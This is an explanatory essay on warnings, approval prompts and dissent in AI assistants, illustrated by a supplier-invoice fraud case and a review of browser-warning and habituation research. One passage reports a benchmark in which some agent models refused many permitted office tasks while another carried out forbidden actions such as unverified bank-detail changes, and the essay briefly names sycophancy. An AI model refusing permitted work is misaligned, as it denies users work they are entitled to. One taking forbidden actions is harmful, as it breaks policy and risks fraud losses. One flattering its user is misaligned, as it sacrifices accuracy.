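# Warnings, Dissent and Deliberate Friction in AI Assistants, and How to Keep Users from Tuning Them Out

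## What is deliberate friction, and what does it mean to tune it out?

Deliberate friction is any step, delay, warning or objection that a designer adds to a product so that a user thinks before acting. Browsers warn people before they open dangerous websites, hospital software warns doctors who prescribe two drugs that interact badly, and AI assistants now ask for confirmation before they send an email or move money. These interruptions prevent some mistakes, but they also take time. People who see them often may tune them out, which means they click past without reading, or read but no longer care.

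Suppose the owner of a small furniture workshop asks an AI assistant to pay a timber supplier's invoice for $8,400. The assistant can see the workshop's email and accounts. The bank account on the invoice differs from the one the workshop has paid for three years and, according to the email that came with it, the supplier has changed banks. That may be true, or it may be business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal takes over or imitates a real mailbox to divert a payment. The FBI puts reported losses from this fraud at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud.

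The owner can't tell from the invoice which it is, but can find out by calling a number the workshop already had. A fraudster could have changed the phone number on the invoice along with the account number. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends using a second channel in this way to verify any request to change account information.

Assistants that handle such payments are already on sale. Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business*, launched in 2026, connects the company's Claude model to accounting and payment services such as QuickBooks and PayPal. Users can either give approval before anything "sends, posts, or pays" or let the job run from end to end. Qonto, a banking service with more than 600,000 business customers in Europe, uses Claude in agents that prepare transfers and wait for the customer's final approval, according to Anthropic.

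### Five ways to slow the owner down

A warning would state the danger and the remedy, for example "This account is new, so phone the supplier before paying." An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse an action before an AI agent takes it. In this case it might show the payee, amount and account number, with no hint that anything is wrong.

The assistant could also dissent, which means disagreeing with the owner's plan and giving reasons. It might advise against paying today because the account is new and the supplier has never announced such a change by email before. To dissent, the assistant has to overcome sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

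The assistant could also require the owner to explain how they confirmed the new account before the payment goes ahead. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people reason for themselves before they can accept a recommendation. Finally, the assistant could hold the payment until the next morning.

These designs help in different ways. The warning and the dissent tell the owner a fact they may have missed, while a bare approval prompt only gives them a chance to notice it. The question reveals that nobody made a particular check, and the delay gives the owner time that they may or may not use. Designers can combine these designs, and there are others. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, collected 73 friction designs from 24 papers and sorted most of them by mechanism: asking more of the user,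 restricting access to something, or changing what the system shows. One of their own chatbot designs hides the reply behind a slider that reveals it for 15 seconds at a time, and another replies only with questions.

In all five versions of the invoice case, the owner can still pay. A hard stop is stricter because the user cannot dismiss it, or can override it only through a separate procedure, such as getting a second person's signature. Nudges and boosts are related ideas from behavioural science. A nudge steers behaviour by changing how choices are presented, without removing options or changing incentives much. Listing "call the supplier" above "pay now" would be a nudge. A boost builds a skill that people can later use on their own, such as spotting a forged invoice.

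### Why anyone would add friction

Much of software design aims to remove friction, and with reason, since people use an assistant to save effort. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that too much ease is also a problem, because it removes the pauses in which people notice that they are acting on impulse or on autopilot. One of their examples of useful friction is the line under ChatGPT's input box that encourages users to verify what they read.

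The autopilot problem is acute with AI output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model writes its errors in the same fluent, confident prose as its correct answers, so the reader gets no cue to slow down. The paper cites lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a model had invented. Checking also takes more time and effort than accepting. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) attributes much uncritical acceptance to people saving time and mental effort, and *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points to earlier research in which reliance rose when checking took more effort. The workshop owner can press "approve" in a second, while reaching someone in the supplier's accounts department could take half the morning.

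People seem to process text only lightly when a chatbot helps them write it. In Chen and Gero's experiment, 24 participants wrote short paragraphs under several conditions and later tried to reproduce them from memory. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.88 for paragraphs written alone and 0.38 for paragraphs written with an ordinary chatbot. The experiment measured memory, not missed errors, but people can't easily catch mistakes in text they barely took in. Participants also took longer, on average, with each of the six friction designs than when they wrote without AI.

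Researchers describe the failure that friction should prevent in terms of both whether the AI was right and whether the user went along with it. In the table, the assistant has prepared the payment to the new account and presents it as ready to send.

| | The owner accepts | The owner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** (the supplier did change banks) | Appropriate reliance: the supplier gets its money | Underreliance: a genuine bill goes unpaid |
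| **The AI is wrong** (the account belongs to a fraudster) | Overreliance: the money is gone | Appropriate self-reliance: the owner stops the fraud |

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms refer to behavior, which Ibrahim and colleagues separate from trust, a state of mind. For example, an owner who distrusts the assistant but is late for a delivery may still press "approve". Appropriate reliance requires both accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output, and friction can improve one while worsening the other. An owner who meets an obstacle at every payment may start refusing good payments, or stop using the assistant.

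One weakness of the table is that an owner who approves everything unread still lands in the top left cell if the supplier really did change banks. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest tracking whether people verify as well as what they accept. The table also assumes there is a right answer. That holds for whether an account number belongs to the supplier, but career advice can be half right, and it is unclear what "wrong" would mean for emotional support. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, which is about AI companions, replaces the right-or-wrong test for emotional support with signs in the conversation that use has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy.

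### Four reasons why a warning fails

Suppose the assistant does warn, and the owner pays anyway. Research on warnings, which long predates chatbots, can help explain what went wrong. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) summarises the model that security researchers have typically used, the Communication–Human Information Processing model. In this model, a warning works only if the person notices it, understands it, believes it, is motivated to heed it and finally acts as its issuer intended.

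The owner may not have noticed it. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, adapted the model to computer security and ranked messages from passive to active. A passive message, such as a small icon, doesn't interrupt the user's work, while the most active ones block it until the user responds. Passive messages are easy to miss. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most visitors to secure websites never looked for the lock icon in their browser. The owner could also miss a grey line of text beneath the payment details, and the solution is to make the message interrupt the owner's work.

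Or the owner may have seen the warning but not understood it. The owner could take "Beneficiary record mismatch" to mean a typing error. Cranor recommends short, jargon-free sentences and specific instructions, because people can understand that there is a danger without knowing what to do about it.

Disbelief is a different problem. The owner may read and understand the warning but conclude that it is mistaken, perhaps because the supplier mentioned a new bank last month or because earlier warnings were false alarms. Clearer wording will not help much, but evidence might, such as the old and new account numbers shown side by side.

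Other owners believe the warning and pay anyway, because the timber has to arrive tomorrow, the supplier won't ship without payment, and a small chance of fraud seems worth taking. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues note in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that even experts dismiss warnings that they understand but consider unimportant. Rejecting a warning after weighing it may be a good or bad decision. The obvious remedy is to make the safe course easier, for instance by displaying the supplier's old phone number next to the warning. This also helps owners who want to check but can't find the number, which Cranor's framework classes as a capability failure.

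In a log of clicks, all of these owners look identical.

### Three ways in which warnings wear out

A warning that once worked may stop working through habituation, which is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. This can happen without the user judging whether the warning is true. If an assistant has shown the same white warning box before each of 200 routine payments, the user may press the button before reading the account number.

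In the cry-wolf effect, people learn, often reasonably, to disregard warnings that have usually been false. For example, a business owner may have called the supplier after each of the last twenty warnings about changed bank details and heard each time that the change was genuine. The owner reads the next warning but doesn't believe it. Cranor also distinguishes this from habituation, treating habituation as a failure of attention and past false alarms as a matter of attitudes and beliefs.

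Alert fatigue is a broader term. It means that people who receive many alerts pay less attention to them, whatever the cause. The owner might get notices about duplicate invoices, low balances and missing tax codes all day long. All are accurate, but few matter, and there are so many that the one about the bank account is easy to miss. Cranor warns that frequent, active warnings about minor hazards can lead people to ignore similar warnings about severe ones. Habituation and the cry-wolf effect can contribute to alert fatigue, and so can lack of time.

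These differences decide what a designer should try. Against habituation, the designer can show the box less often or use a polymorphic warning, which looks different each time. The cry-wolf effect requires a more accurate detector, since a polymorphic warning would only draw the owner's eyes back to a message that is still usually wrong. An overloaded owner needs fewer alerts, even if that means dropping some accurate ones. In practice, the causes occur together. In *Here's My Cert, So Trust Me, Maybe?*, Akhawe, Amann and colleagues studied the errors that browsers report when they cannot establish a secure connection. Browsers cannot tell attacks from harmless server faults, and attacks are rare. Users therefore get used to false warnings, which use up the attention they would need for a real one.

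### Hits, false alarms and clicks that are not mistakes

A warning is a hit if the danger is present and a false alarm if it is not. If the assistant flags every changed account number, it will produce a hit for every fraud of this type and a false alarm each time an honest supplier changes accounts.

Some AI agents already show this tension when they decide for themselves whether to proceed. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 models on matched pairs of simulated office tasks. In each pair, company records or policy forbade the action in one case and allowed it in the other. One forbidden action was changing bank details without a call-back. GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol avoided harm in 99.1% of the forbidden cases, but left 15.8% and 11.6% of the permitted tasks unfinished. Seed 2.1 Pro left only 4.3% unfinished, but did something prohibited in 16.8% of the forbidden cases. An unfinished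 task is not always a false alarm, since an agent can fail for other reasons. The tradeoff is also not fixed. Gemini 4 avoided harm in 98.2% of forbidden cases and left 5.8% of permitted tasks unfinished, so agents that are better at distinguishing forbidden from permitted actions can avoid more harm while leaving less permitted work unfinished.

About half of Zhao and Lin's cases are forbidden, whereas fraud would typically make up a much smaller share of a real workshop's payments. The share of checked cases in which the danger is present is called the base rate. A low base rate reduces the positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that are correct, because even a good detector will wrongly flag some of the many honest payments. The owner's experience of the warnings depends far more on how often they are correct than on how many frauds the detector would catch.

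It also determines how to read the most common statistic in this field, the click-through rate, which is the share of warnings that users dismiss to continue what they were doing. Akhawe and Felt write in *Alice in Warningland* that a user who clicks through may have ignored a warning they did not read or understand, or may have made an informed decision that the warning was false or that their computer was safe from the attack. For browser warnings about malware and phishing, where false alarms are extremely rare, they put the ideal rate close to 0%.

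It is harder to choose an ideal clickthrough rate for warnings about a website's security certificate, because many of them are false. Some people think users should turn back even when the warning is false, so that website owners have a reason to fix their certificates. Others think users should have enough information to recognise false warnings, which would make the ideal rate 0% for true warnings and 100% for false ones. Akhawe and Felt aim for 0% for both, provided browsers keep false warnings to a minimum.

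Adherence, the share of warnings after which users do what the warning recommends, is closer to what a designer wants to know than the click-through rate is. It cannot be found by subtracting the click-through rate from 100%, because a user can both adhere and click through, or do neither. The workshop owner might cancel the payment without ringing anyone, which would be neither. Or the owner might ring the supplier, learn that the new account is genuine, and then dismiss the warning, which the log would record as a click-through even though the owner had followed the recommendation.

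## Which browser warnings did people heed, and why?

For years, many security researchers assumed that people ignore browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt quote Felten and McGraw's well-known prediction that people choosing between security and dancing pigs "will pick dancing pigs every time". Early evidence seemed to support this view. In 2006, Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 people to tell real websites from fakes. When a warning appeared, 15 quickly clicked through it without reading, and only one could later describe its contents.

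Later laboratory results were more mixed. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman and colleagues told 60 people they were taking part in an online shopping study, then sent them phishing emails that looked like order confirmations. Participants who followed the links saw a phishing warning. Internet Explorer's passive warning did not interrupt them, and 90% of those who saw it fell for the attack. The figure was 45% for Internet Explorer's active warning and zero for Firefox's.

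Interrupting people did not always stop them. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine and colleagues studied certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot verify that it has reached the site the user asked for. They had 100 people look up information on the websites of their bank and a university library. At the bank's site, 90% clicked through the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, compared with 55% in Firefox 3. At the library's site, the rates were 5 to 10 points higher. In an earlier online survey by the same researchers, fewer than half of 409 respondents said they would continue.

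Laboratory studies probably exaggerate this kind of recklessness. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In an earlier study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning at a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

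### What 25 million warnings showed

Akhawe and Felt avoided the problem by measuring ordinary browsing. They used telemetry, the usage data that browsers send to their makers if users agree, to record 25,405,944 warnings in Firefox and Chrome in May and June 2013. All were full-page warnings that users could bypass. The table shows how often users clicked through.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
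|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most users heeded the warning. The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable of the six because it comes from a test version of the browser and fewer than 11,000 warnings, compared with 16.7 million certificate warnings in Chrome. People who volunteer their data may also worry less about privacy than others, but that would tend to raise the click-through rates.

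Accuracy probably explains much of the difference between the rows. Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on Google's list of dangerous sites, and these warnings were false far less often than certificate warnings. Earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure websites triggered a false certificate warning. But accuracy doesn't explain why Chrome's users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox's users.

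### Why was Chrome's certificate warning so much weaker?

Akhawe and Felt doubted that effort explained why Firefox and Chrome users responded differently to certificate warnings, even though getting past one took three clicks in Firefox and only one in Chrome. Malware and phishing warnings took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet Chrome users still clicked through more often. About 85% of Firefox users who reached the last of the three certificate steps confirmed it, so most people seem to have decided before they began clicking.

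The warnings also looked different. Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, which could account for part of the gap. But the two browsers' malware warnings also looked different, and their click-through rates were much closer.

Some of the 37-point gap came from which warnings were counted. Chrome did not let users bypass certificate warnings on certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. The click-through rates exclude warnings that users could not bypass, which made up 20% of Chrome's total and 1% of Firefox's. If Chrome's users would never have clicked through on those sites, the exclusion could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

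Finally, Firefox by default permanently stored a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome kept no lasting record. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who encounters two sites that trigger warnings, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. Firefox would show two warnings, one of which the person dismisses, for a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome would show ten, of which the person dismisses nine, for a rate of 90%. This difference in storage can therefore produce a large gap in click-through rates even when people behave identically. Repeated warnings might also make people pay less attention to each one.

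### Did anyone read them?

People who clicked through a warning decided faster than those who left. In Chrome, 47% of those who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took 3.5 seconds. Akhawe and Felt infer that people who proceed have often thought less about the decision, though someone who recognises a familiar fault on a familiar site would also decide quickly.

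The type of fault mattered too. Chrome's users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, an organisation the browser does not recognise. The rate was 62.8% for certificates that belonged to a different web address and 57.4% for expired ones. Untrusted issuers were the most common fault, and users dealt with those warnings fastest, which is consistent with users growing tired of warnings they see often. Surprise could also explain the difference, because an expired certificate triggers a warning on a site that used to work, whereas a site with an untrusted issuer triggers one from the start.

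Either way, the differences suggest that some Chrome users noticed what the warning was about. Firefox put this information in its last dialog box, where users confirmed at similar rates, between 80% and 88%, for all the common certificate errors. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". Facts that should affect the user's decision therefore belong in the main message.

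Users showed other signs of thinking about the warnings. When Firefox users opened the last dialog box, they unticked the option to store their decision permanently 21.3% of the time, perhaps because they were still wary of the site.

### What the Chrome experiments changed

Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested the explanations directly in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*. (SSL is an older name for the encryption that certificates support.) In August 2013, they randomly assigned Chrome users to seven versions of the certificate warning and recorded 130,754 showings. A copy of Firefox's warning, shown inside Chrome, lowered the click-through rate from 67.9% to 56.1%, which accounted for 12 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The researchers estimated that adding Firefox's final dialog box would have raised this to about 20 points, so design explained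 between a third and a half of the gap.

Several changes had almost no effect. Adding a picture of a policeman to Chrome's own warning produced a click-through rate of 68.9%, slightly worse than with no picture, and a picture of a criminal produced 66.5%. Removing the human figure from the Firefox copy made no difference, nor did restyling it to look like a Google product. Of the users who took the first step past the Firefox copy, 98% also took the second, so an extra click that requires nothing new of people adds very little friction.

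A full redesign did far better. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote the text in plain language under the heading "Your connection is not private", made the safe choice a bright blue button, and put the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". They call this opinionated design because the layout shows which choice the designers recommend. These studies count anyone who does not proceed as adhering, which makes sense when the recommendation is to turn back.

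In a field experiment in the summer of 2014, 30.9% of users adhered to the old warning. Adherence was 32.1% with new text in the old layout and 58.3% with the new text in a new layout, which had a grey background. The designers had expected a yellow background to do better, but adherence to that version was 53.3%. After Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later, so novelty is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The experiment didn't test the new layout's blue button and hidden link separately, so either may account for most of the layout's effect. Some users may also have believed they had no way to continue, though the team watched Google's help forum for such complaints and found none.

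The new text hardly improved comprehension. The team showed the text of five warnings to people in short online surveys and collected 7,537 responses. One question was about what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email, and the two possible answers were that a hacker might read their messages or that they might get malware. The first answer was correct, and 49.2% of those who saw the new text chose it, which is no better than guessing, compared with 37.7% of those who saw Chrome's old text. Another question was about what a hacker might see if they ignored a warning on a bank's website. With either text, 18% picked the correct answer, bank statements. Most chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer.

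So the text improved understanding slightly but had little effect on behaviour, while the layout changed what people did even though they still didn't understand much. This is good if the recommendation is right. But Felt and colleagues could not tell real attacks from false alarms in their data, so they don't know whether the new warning helped people distinguish the two or only made them turn back more often.

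### How long should a browser store a decision?

The other half of the gap between the browsers led to a further experiment. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt varied how long Chrome stored a user's decision to bypass a certificate warning, across 1.6 million warnings. Users heeded 56% of warnings when Chrome stored the decision only until the browser restarted, 70% when it stored it for a week, and 75% when it stored it for three months.

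The longer a browser stores a decision to bypass a warning, the longer a person who wrongly trusts a site stays exposed. Weinberger and Felt estimated this risk with the "regret rate", which is how often people who had bypassed a warning turned back when the same warning reappeared. The rate was 16% when the browser stored decisions until restart, 21% when it stored them for a week and 26% when it stored them for three months. Weinberger and Felt chose a week, and Google adopted it in 2015.

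At least part of the rise in adherence came from showing fewer warnings rather than from users taking greater care. As in the example of the nine visits, storing decisions removes the warnings that users would have dismissed again, which raises the percentage even if nobody changes their mind. Users were still better off because they saw fewer pointless warnings. Weinberger and Felt hoped this would eventually make people trust the remaining warnings more, but the experiment did not test that.

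### Why people trusted the site over the warning

People are more likely to ignore a malware warning about a website they know, even when the warning is accurate. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues analysed nearly 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome from early 2014. Users clicked through 25.4% of the warnings about sites in their browsing history and 13.1% of those about other sites. The daily rate for familiar sites ranged from 15.6% to 54.3%, and the researchers could not establish why.

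The researchers then asked Chrome users recruited online to imagine a malware warning on YouTube and another on an unknown blog. In the basic version of the survey, 37% said they would continue to YouTube and 3% to the blog. The warnings were hypothetical, but participants' explanations suggest why they trusted YouTube more. One wrote, "I'd assume that the malware block is in error." Others said they used the site all the time and had never had a problem. These participants seemed not to realise that criminals can temporarily take over a reputable site and use it to spread malware.

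People may be more likely to heed a warning when another source confirms it. In February 2013, a compromised advertising network set off malware warnings on YouTube and ABC News, and news outlets told people to heed them. Chrome's daily click-through rate for malware warnings fell from 15% to 8%, then went back up when the warnings on those sites stopped. This was a single incident, but knowing the sites did not make people dismiss the warnings.

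The workshop owner could make the same mistake, because a criminal who has taken over the supplier's mailbox benefits from the owner's trust in the firm. If a warning only calls the invoice suspicious, the owner may dismiss it because this supplier has always been honest. It would be better to explain that someone else may control the supplier's email account even if the supplier is honest.

*An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings in the field* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users to explain their reactions to real warnings when they encountered them. Their reasons varied widely with the situation, and unlike some older research, the study found no dominant failure, such as habituation, that stopped people from deciding well. Habituation would be hard to detect this way, since people can't easily report that they weren't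 paying attention, and experiments on repeated exposure do find that attention fades. But the result counts against the idea that a single fix would make people heed every warning. The researchers concluded that designers now need to clear up a range of smaller misunderstandings.

### What browsers do now

In October 2026, Google added an active warning to Chrome that asks all users for permission before the browser opens a public website without HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection. Without encryption, an attacker on the network can read or alter what passes between the user and the site. Chrome had previously marked this danger only with a "Not Secure" label. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain why the label fell short. People overlook it, the browser can't display it during a brief redirect, and it appears only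 after the connection has exposed the user's data.

Google waited to warn Chrome users about pages without HTTPS until the warning would be rare. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30% to 45% of pages opened in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015, and 95% to 99% did by about 2020. Even then, a warning for every remaining page would have been disruptive. Chrome therefore doesn't warn about private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, or repeat the warning for insecure sites that a person visits regularly. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

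The full release has produced similar figures. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, quotes Google's finding that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. A user's permission lapses only after two weeks without a visit to the site. These figures show that the friction is light, but they don't measure how many people turn back.

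Browser makers still disagree about what a warning should say. In *HTTPS-Only Modes*, Davitt and Murdoch compared the warnings for sites without HTTPS. Chrome's had two sentences and Microsoft Edge's had 16, and Edge's first tip was to use the unencrypted connection. The researchers also surveyed 28 people who knew about Tor Browser, which is designed for anonymity, and 23 said that the risk depends on what the user does on the site, such as logging in. Firefox's warning tells users not to enter sensitive information if they continue, but none of the warnings mentions what kind of site the user is about to visit. Davitt and Murdoch leave open whether a warning should try to deter everyone or help people judge for themselves.

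Some users may soon see more certificate warnings. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificates that depend on issuers' ECDSA P-256 keys, as part of a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption. Visitors to sites that miss the deadline will get a full-page warning, even if no one is attacking their connection.

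### What an assistant can borrow

Accuracy is the hardest part to copy, because an assistant that flags every changed bank account will mostly raise false alarms. It could flag only the changes that come with other signs of fraud, such as a reply address that differs from the supplier's usual one.

A clear recommendation is much easier to provide. The assistant could offer a large button that calls the supplier's old number, with a smaller link for paying anyway. Judging by Chrome's redesign, this would probably lead to more calls even if the owner never understood how the fraud works. But owners would probably follow the recommendation just as often when the assistant was wrong. Turning back from a safe website usually does little harm, but a workshop that holds back a genuine payment may not get its timber.

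If the assistant stored the owner's decisions, the owner would not have to confirm the same account every month. It should store the result of a check, such as a phone call to the supplier, and not just that the owner once pressed "pay anyway". Weinberger and Felt also had Chrome delete a stored exception as soon as the site presented a valid certificate, because the earlier certificate error might have been an attack. Similarly, if the supplier's next invoice showed the old account number, the assistant should discard the owner's approval of the new one and ask the owner again.

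People may not heed an assistant as often as they heed a browser. Felt and colleagues noted that most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, but an agent that handles email, payments and files could ask for attention many times a day, about dangers that have little in common. A browser's advice is also always to go back, whereas an assistant might have to recommend a phone call in one case and a corrected amount in another, so the owner would have to read the message to know what to do.

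## Why does a repeated warning lose its effect?

When people see warnings several times a day, as they might with an AI assistant, they start to ignore even the ones they understand, probably in large part because of habituation.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), explain habituation with a theory that Groves and Thompson proposed in 1970. When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. Each time the warning appears again, the brain compares it with this model without the person noticing. If the two match, the brain responds less and relies on the model, so the person looks less closely at the warning. Each further match makes the model more stable.

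A break from the warning can restore the response. The mental model of the warning fades as other memories do, so when the warning returns, it matches the model less well and seems partly new. The theory predicts only a partial recovery after a day because the model doesn't disappear in that time. Changing the warning can also revive the response. If the box turns red or gains a symbol, it no longer fits the model and attention returns, which psychologists call sensitisation. Polymorphic warnings rely on this effect.

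In an appendix, Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit, which is a learned action that a cue triggers because the action has served the person's goals before. Habituation makes the workshop owner look less carefully at the box, while habit makes the owner choose "approve" sooner.

### Five days in a scanner

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) observed the process with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of nerve activity. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning and fell further with later ones.

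Those results came from single sessions. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* tested 15 people in a scanner at the same time of day on five consecutive days, while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 160 images of security warnings and 100 of ordinary software, for three seconds each, and rated how severe the content was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half rotated through four variations: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. Twenty of the software images were new each day, which let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness, because tiredness would also weaken responses to new images.

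Participants' eyes came to rest on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. The researchers estimated that this count fell by about 0.25 with each showing of a warning, or roughly 0.76 between the first and fourth showings of the day. Overnight it rose by 0.37, about half of the loss. Brain scans also showed partial recovery on most mornings, but not on the last. A user who sees the same warning every day therefore starts each morning a little less attentive than the morning before.

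Attention to the changing warnings declined more slowly, both within a day and over the week. It did not recover more overnight, although the researchers had expected it to. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues point out that four simple variations were enough to slow the decline, even though participants saw each one 20 times a day.

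Fifteen people is a small sample for the subtler comparisons, such as the one about overnight recovery. Scientists also debate why the brain responds less to a repeated image. Nerve cells may tire, or the brain may have learned to predict the image, and the appendix to the 2018 paper suggests that both happen. A larger problem is that the scans measured attention, not decisions. Someone could glance briefly at a familiar warning and still obey it because they recognise it.

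### Three weeks of permission warnings

The second experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* measured people's behavior. The researchers built an app store for Android phones and told students it belonged to somebody else. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to download, try and rank three apps. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Some were harmless, such as setting an alarm, while others were worrying, such as deleting the user's photos or recording from the microphone at any time.

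Students had instructions not to install any app that requested one of four risky permissions, and they had to pass a quiz on the four. Failure to understand the warning therefore can't explain much of what followed. Adherence here meant cancelling the installation of a risky app.

The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday. For 55 of them, the warning always had the same design. For the other 47, its appearance changed at random each time among four of 16 variations, with a new set of four every four days. Adherence started at 87% in both groups. After three weeks, it had fallen to 55% with the fixed warning and 76% with the changing one.

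Fewer than five warnings a day were therefore enough to weaken the effect of a warning that nearly everyone had obeyed at first. The experiment was somewhat artificial, because students were completing an assigned task and Android does not use those four permissions. But the students used their own phones at times and places they chose, which is much closer to ordinary life than lying in a scanner.

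### The decay curve

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 2,695 warnings that contained a risky permission. It predicts the log-odds of adherence, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that a user adheres divided by the chance that the user does not. For a typical user of the fixed warning who has already seen *n* warnings, harmless ones included, the core of the model is:

log-odds = 2.082 − 0.027 × *n*

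A log-odds value x corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x). The last row of the table roughly describes an average student at the end, after 15 weekdays at 4.74 warnings a day, or about 71 warnings in total.

| Warnings seen | Log-odds | Odds of adhering | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.082 | 8.0 to 1 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.732 | 2.1 to 1 | 67.5% |
| 71 | 0.165 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |

Each warning cut the odds of adherence by just under 3%, too little to notice from day to day. For the polymorphic warning, the log-odds fell by only 0.012 per warning, less than half as fast. If a user of that warning also started at log-odds of 2.082, the model would predict 77% adherence after 71 warnings, close to the observed 76%.

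The table leaves out recovery after rest. The full model adds 0.787 to the log-odds of adherence when a user sees a risky warning after a break of at least a day. After 71 warnings, that would raise adherence from 54% to 72%. However, the evidence for the size of this increase is thin, because it is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that rest cannot make adherence worse.

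The model assumes that log-odds fall in a straight line, so in percentage points the decline is slow at first and then speeds up. The brain scans showed nearly the opposite, with a steep drop at the second exposure and smaller ones later. The equation summarises three weeks of behaviour well enough, but using it to predict the third month would be risky.

### Had the students learned that nothing bad would happen?

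The instructions warned students that risky apps could harm their phones or privacy and put future users at risk, and that they might lose course credit for reviewing too many of them. But installing a risky app had no bad consequences for any student. Students may have read the warning as carefully on the last day as on the first and concluded that it did not matter, which would be the cry-wolf effect rather than habituation.

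Vance and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. Both groups had the same harmless experience, but adherence stayed much higher among students whose warning kept changing. The results also match those of the scanner experiment, in which repetition alone reduced attention.

The comparison between the groups is strong evidence that the warning's appearance mattered. Students were randomly assigned to a fixed or a changing warning, so if they had only learned that risky apps were harmless, adherence should have fallen about equally in both groups. The changing designs also do not seem to have been more striking in themselves, because both groups began at 87%. Adherence to the fixed warning fell by 32 points, and 21 of those points, the gap between the groups at the end, therefore depended on the warning looking the same each time.

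The comparison does not explain why even the polymorphic warning lost 11 points. Students may have become habituated to the variations, grown bored with the task or learned that nothing bad followed the warning. The 21 points could also have another explanation. If students applied less of what they had learned about the old box to one that looked different, variety would have slowed the cry-wolf effect itself.

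In a survey at the end, students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.97 for the safe ones. This gives the authors some further support, because people who had decided that the permissions were harmless would presumably have given lower ratings. But the question was about the permissions in general, and a student could worry about apps that delete photos while believing that no app in this store would do so.

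To separate the two explanations properly, an experiment would have to vary both the warning's appearance and the consequences of ignoring it. It could, for instance, take a small sum from some participants whenever they installed a risky app. If people who kept losing money still heeded an unchanging warning less and less, habituation would be the better explanation. Both processes probably affect the workshop owner at once, since most changes of bank details are genuine and the warning looks the same each time.

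### Making people handle the text

Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation. Another approach is to make users interact with its important text. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested several designs they called attractors. One made users drag the mouse across the important text before the risky button would work, and another made them retype it. A third moved a yellow highlight towards the text and kept the button disabled for five seconds.

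In the first experiment, 2,277 people who believed they were reviewing online games reached a fake box asking to install Microsoft's Silverlight software. The box gave the publisher's name as "Microsoft" to some people and "Miicr0s0ft" to others. With an ordinary box, 63% installed the genuine version and 61% the suspicious one, so the name made almost no difference. When the box had a moving highlight and a delay, 60% installed the genuine version and 31% the suspicious one.

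The design thus helped people tell good requests from bad ones, an effect that the data on Chrome's redesign could not show. It barely discouraged people who faced a good request.

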